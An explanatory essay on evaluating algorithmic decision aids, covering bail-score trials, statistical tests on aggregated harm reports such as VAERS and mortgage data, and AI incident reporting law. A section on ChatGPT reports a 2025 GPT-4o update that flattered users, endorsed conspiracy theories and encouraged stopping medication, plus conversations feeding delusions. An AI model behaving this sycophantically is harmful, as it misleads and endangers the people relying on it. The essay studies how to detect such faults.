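To see how large the distortions might be, Raji and Liu took the Dane County data and reassigned the cases to two or three imaginary judges who behaved as the models prescribe. They ran each simulation 1,000 times. Changing how they distributed the scored cases among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The tenfold figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it comes from the smallest group, 154 of the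 1,891 defendants, and a ratio doesn't show how many decisions would change.

To simulate limited capacity, they varied the score at which the algorithm recommends detention. They report in the main text that a lower threshold, which means more warnings, reduced the measured effect, but in the appendix they describe the reverse. Both seem possible under the model, because a lower threshold makes the judge less responsive but also creates more cases where the algorithm disagrees with the judge and could change the decision. In the third set of simulations, on trust, less accurate recommendations lowered the measured effect.

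These simulations can't show that real judges behave in any of these ways, because the behaviour is built into them. The decisions that simulated judges supposedly make on their own are also the real judge's recorded ones, including those made after seeing a score. Raji and Liu acknowledge this, calling the simulations semi-synthetic and "meant to illustrate our model numerically". One underappreciated result is that the effects on whether decisions were correct were typically about ten times smaller than the effects on the decisions themselves, so an experimenter could badly misjudge how much a judge relies on a score and still be roughly right about whether the score helps.

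Data from Dane County give some idea of how much exposure could have mattered there. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had. That suggests the scores changed the decision in nearly a fifth of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with the recommendation. In the exposure model above, showing scores in every case could at most double this proportion, and only if the baseline b were zero. But Raji and Liu also consider a threshold version, in which a judge ignores the scores until they appear often enough and then always follows them. A trial that stayed below the threshold could miss a very large effect.

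### The dispute over spillovers

Imai and colleagues had tested their trial for interference by checking whether the judge's decisions depended on how many scores the judge had seen on the previous hearing day. They compared the actual pattern with patterns produced by randomly reassigning the earlier day's scores, and found nothing unusual (p = 0.71). However, they estimated that the test had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if seeing scores in all of the previous day's cases, rather than none, multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7, so they advised caution.

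Raji and Liu reply that the test measures the wrong thing. In their models, the judge responds to the share of all earlier cases that had scores, which soon settles at about half. The judge heard roughly seven cases a day. After 500 cases, a day on which all seven had scores would raise that share from 50% to just under 51%, and no test could detect the effect of such a small change. Their objection seems right. The test also measures whether decisions became harsher overall, but a judge who followed the scores more closely would be harsher with some defendants and more lenient with others.

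But if exposure never varies, one judge's data can't support the exposure theory either. The paper's appendix gives some weak evidence for the theory from the real decisions. On days when the judge saw more scores, the judge agreed with them somewhat more often in the cases that had them (a correlation of 0.26), and the pattern carried over to the next day (0.24). Raji and Liu call this far from conclusive. It also fits poorly with their reply, since a long-run average barely changes from one day to the next. If the correlations are real, the judge responds mainly to recent exposure, and a larger study using a test like the original one might well detect that.

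### Randomising judges instead of cases

A better experiment would assign each judge to see scores in all cases or in none, or vary the share of scored cases from judge to judge. Economists already use such designs when they expect the people in a study to affect one another.

Experiments that give scores to some judges and not others need a lot of judges. Raji and Liu's example works with two because the judges are identical. With two real judges, nobody could separate the effect of the scores from a difference in strictness. Suppose judges' detention rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. Ten judges with scores and ten without would give an estimate with a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many cases each judge heard. That could detect an effect of 14 points but would be far too imprecise to distinguish 14 from 10. Many counties don't have twenty judges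 who set bail. Large enough trials are easier to run in medicine, and Raji and Liu cite a trial of prompts about antibiotics for pneumonia that randomised 59 hospitals.

Larger trials of the bail scores have so far not used this design. *Triage Score* uses a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, which randomized defendants rather than judges to determine whether the judge would see the scores. The analysis still assumes that scores in other cases don't influence a judge's decision, although the paper cites work that relaxes this assumption.

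### What changed for defendants

Later analyses of the Dane County trial asked whether the scores made decisions better. A judge can release someone who goes on to commit a crime, or impose cash bail on someone who would not have. The second kind of error is invisible, because nobody sees how that person would have behaved with a signature bond. This is the selective labels problem again, but randomisation offers a way round it. For people who would not offend if released:

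P(cash bail) = P(would not offend) − P(released and did not offend)

where each probability is a share of all defendants and the left-hand side counts only people in this group. The first term on the right is unknown, but it should be the same for cases with and without scores, so it cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail.

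Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results, after two years of follow-up, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They refer to court commissioners rather than one judge, but if several people made the decisions, each probably still saw scores in about half of their cases. The scores shifted decisions modestly in the recommended direction. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the scores were available and 58% when they were not. But 28% of defendants in the scored cases were involved in new criminal activity, against 27% in the others, a difference easily explained by chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change either.

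Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they describe as guesses. The scores may have been poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Or bail may have had little influence on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court after one bail decision but not after another.

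If the second explanation is right, the exposure problem matters much less for crime than for decisions. Suppose showing scores in every case had changed the bail decision for another 10% of defendants, and these were a typical mix. Only about 0.5% of all defendants would then have behaved differently. The rest of that 10% would have behaved the same either way, though some would have had to find the money for bail.

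## What reports from affected people can show

A randomised trial measures the outcomes its designers chose. The people a system affects may notice problems the designers didn't think of, but each of them sees only their own case. Someone refused a mortgage can't tell whether the lender is strict with everyone or harder on people like her. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* proposes finding out by letting people report harm as it happens and checking whether any group files more than its share of the reports.

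### From a share of reports to a level of risk

Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants are under 30, and they file 35% of the complaints about unfair refusals. Their share of reports is 1.75 times their share of applicants. The proposed test asks whether this ratio exceeds a threshold β that somebody has set:

share of reports > β × share of population

Extra reports can mean more harm or just more willingness to complain. To separate the two, let R stand for filing a report, Y for suffering the harm and G for belonging to the group. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two shares equals P(R | G) ÷ P(R). Now assume that the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the population does on average:

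P(R | G) ÷ P(Y | G) ≤ b × P(R) ÷ P(Y)

Rearranging gives a lower limit on the group's relative risk, which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate:

P(Y | G) ÷ P(Y) ≥ (1/b) × P(R | G) ÷ P(R) ≥ β/b

If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. If b is 1.75, this lower bound falls to 1, and a greater readiness to complain could explain the whole excess in reports. Because b can't be determined from the reports, the conclusion depends on the value assumed for it.

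The test can't flag very large groups when β is high. A group that makes up 60% of the population could never exceed a β of 2, because it would have to file more than 120% of the reports. But if two groups exceed their population shares by the same factor, the test will usually flag the larger one first, because more of the reports come from it.

### Checking after every report

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if people run it once. If they rerun it after each new report, they will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many reports arrive.

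The version that performed best overall in the paper's experiments works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and, before every report, bets that it will come from that group. Each report multiplies the group's money by

1 + λ(x − βm)

where x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise, m is the group's share of the population, and λ is the size of the bet.

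If a group makes up 10% of the population, β is 2 and λ is 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and each other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bets make no money on average. The chance that a starting stake of $1 ever reaches $10 is then at most one in ten. Reaching $10 is therefore evidence, at an error level of 0.1, that the group files more than 20% of reports.

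Testing many groups creates more chances of a false alarm, so the method multiplies the target by the number of groups. With 29 groups, each needs $290 instead of $10. If every second report came from our group, its money would pass $10 after about 20 reports and $290 after about 50. Reaching the higher target takes far fewer than 29 times as many reports because the winnings compound. The real test also adjusts λ based on how earlier bets turned out.

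The basic version assumes that reports arrive independently. In the example, 17 reports in a row from the group would pass $290, so one person in the group could set off the alarm by filing 17 times. An administrator would need some way to count people as well as reports.

### The vaccine test

The authors tried the method on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US database of health problems that follow vaccination. They ran the test on the COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in the order the reports had arrived. The test used 29 groups defined by age and sex, an error level of 0.1 and a β of 2.

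The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. In about 80 of 100 random reorderings of the reports, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports.

The result is impressive, but doctors already suspected myocarditis. The authors reply that an administrator would have known where to look from case studies in early 2021. That seems fair, though it means the test identified the group and not the side effect. Searching for both is statistically feasible. With 1,000 possible side effects, the target in the betting example would rise to $290,000, which takes about 110 reports to reach. But many illnesses are more common at certain ages anyway, so the search would raise many alarms unrelated to the vaccine.

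Myocarditis has this problem too. It is more common in young men even without vaccination, and the test compares vaccinated groups only with one another. Existing monitoring usually compares reports with the number of cases expected from past rates. The authors say their algorithms could use this baseline, but someone would have to redo the reasoning about reporting rates. The flag was a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove that the vaccine was responsible.

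The vaccination data gave coverage by age and by sex but not by both together, so the authors estimated group sizes by multiplying the two shares. The result doesn't depend much on these estimates. The test uses only the product of β and the group's share, so raising β from 2 to 3 has the same effect as assuming the group is 50% larger. At a β of 3, the test still flagged young men after 80 reports, on 5 April.

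Reporting habits are harder to deal with. Nobody knew how readily young men reported myocarditis compared with other people, and news stories about young men with myocarditis could have raised their b without any change in risk. Publicity that prompted every group equally would not matter. The researchers propose making an explicit assumption about reporting, choosing β accordingly, and rerunning the test with higher values if an alarm comes quickly. The reruns need no further correction. They show how different a group's reporting habits would have to be to explain the excess. At a β of 3, young men would have had to file at least three times as many reports per case as average, though the reruns can't show whether they did.

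### The mortgage experiment

Mortgages allow a better check because lending records show who was actually refused. The Markup, a news organisation, had found racial disparities in 2019 US mortgage approvals that persisted after its reporters controlled for applicants' finances. The researchers took data on about 183,000 applicants for conventional loans from three of the largest lenders and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were healthy relative to income.

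The records contain no complaints, so the authors simulated them, assuming that only refused applicants would complain. In one version, 90% of those with healthy finances reported, falling to 10% of those with the worst. In another, everybody reported. The third reversed the first, so that most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm in question. With the betting test, the averages over 100 random orders were:

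| Who reports most | Reports until first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports until first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially healthy applicants | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Financially struggling applicants | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In one of the 100 runs behind the 16,425 figure, the test had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports. The authors recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which makes sense because the waiting time climbs steeply as β increases.

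The results in the bottom row are surprisingly good. In that version, some groups filed up to 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average, so a β of 1.2 guarantees a relative risk of only 1.2 ÷ 2.7, or 0.44. A flagged group may therefore have no excess harm. The test probably did well because the groups that lenders refused most often overall were also the ones they refused most often despite healthy finances. It might do worse on other data. A faster test with only an approximate error guarantee, run on the same pattern of reports with a β of 1.6, flagged groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05.

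The definition of harm is also a poor measure of discrimination. Harm is measured as the share of everyone in a group who were financially healthy but refused. Suppose 80% of group A's applicants are healthy and the lender refuses 10% of those, while 40% of group B's are healthy and the lender refuses 20% of those. Measured harm is 8% in both groups, although the lender is twice as likely to refuse a healthy applicant from group B. Comparing reports with each group's share of healthy applicants would fix this, but an outside administrator might not know that share.

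### From reports to action

In a position paper they revised in June 2026, Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting". People report specific experiences with a particular system, an administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate that system, and certain results lead to action, such as an investigation or the withdrawal of an update. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the basic choices that somebody must also make for such a scheme: which events to report, what to record about them, who must or may report, and who receives the information.

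Tying reports to one system excludes most existing AI incident databases, which collect news stories about any system. Their totals are hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how often a system does harm, but also on how many people use it and how often anyone reports the harm. They searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the twelve covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six of the twelve entries concerned individual people, so nearly all of the apparent increase in cases came from a few entries.

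How useful reports are depends largely on who runs the scheme. A developer knows when it changed the product, can gather more data and can fix the fault itself, but it can also define the problem narrowly or withhold an unwelcome result. A client, such as a hospital that buys software, can press the supplier and change how its own staff use the product. An outsider, such as a regulator or charity, sees little beyond the reports and has to rely on publicity or the courts to get changes made.

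Outsiders also struggle to stay funded and to prove their influence. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted following, and YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, by contrast, which gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, contributed to legislation. An outsider still seems the best choice to collect reports of discrimination, because that is where a developer has the most reason to dislike the finding. The developer is better placed to collect reports of a fault that spreads to millions of users within days.

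### Complaints about ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained on social media that it had become sycophantic. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Its own tests had missed the problem, so the episode is good evidence that users can find faults that developers miss.

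Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter worked as a crude form of aggregation by showing that many people had the same complaint. They contrast this with Reddit threads from around the same time, which described people whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed "spiritual delusions" but led to no comparable action. They admit a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI could fix the sycophancy by restoring the old version but had no such easy remedy for the delusions. The comparison still shows a weakness of social media, which favours faults that are funny or shocking and affect nearly everyone.

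Recht later worked on a more systematic approach, without Raji, in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy or feeling attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The team found that sequential tests could have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before the rollback.

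That would have been a useful warning, but the number of posts can rise without harm rising. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone described a positive effect. Reddit users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the public, and they write about what seems worth posting. According to OpenAI, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about companionship and social or emotional topics. But in the week after GPT-5's release, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints on the forum involved emotional engagement, so a small share of use can matter a great deal to the people concerned.

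### Two public databases and a hospital

The US government runs both VAERS and a database of complaints about banks and lenders, but uses them differently. VAERS staff look for vaccine side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in the financial complaints, though this is hard for outsiders to confirm because an agency can use complaints to decide whom to investigate without saying so. But academic researchers have found worrying patterns in the complaints, so the data could support more than case-by-case replies.

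Real reports are messy, as a hospital study shows. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined doctors' comments on software that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. Neither Raji nor Recht was a co-author. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors, but only 55 doctors left written comments, 467 in total. The team removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and sorted the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, 72 comments (18.5%), concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions.

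These comments establish that the software makes potentially dangerous mistakes, but not how often. Dividing 72 by 50,123 gives about one in 700 appointments, but doctors can correct an error without reporting it, and most doctors never left a comment. The topics also don't show where the software is weakest. The second-largest group, 67 comments about sleep medicine, seems to have come mainly from one specialist, and limiting each doctor to ten comments did not remove it. The hospital could measure the error rate by checking a random sample of notes against recordings, and it would know from the comments to look closely at medication.

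### Flaw disclosure and the law

Another 2025 proposal, by Longpre and colleagues, sets out an organised process for people to report flaws they find in AI systems, including a worksheet for describing the flaw. Dai and colleagues would borrow much of this process but consider it insufficient, because it doesn't require anyone to combine reports or act on the overall pattern. Combining reports matters more for some harms than for others. If a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, one report that engineers can reproduce may be enough to get it fixed, whereas a single refused mortgage proves very little, however well the applicant documents it.

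Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to believe the Act has been broken complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account when monitoring the market. The right is still limited in practice. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for many high-risk systems have also been postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so for now there are fewer duties that people could report as breached.

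The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish those reports. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require a handful of frontier developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, but not errors such as a wrong dose in a patient's notes.

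Even if Article 85 worked, it would differ from the scheme that Raji and Recht helped to design. It invites complaints from people who already have grounds to suspect a breach, and a person who is refused a loan may have no such grounds until somebody compares her case with other people's.
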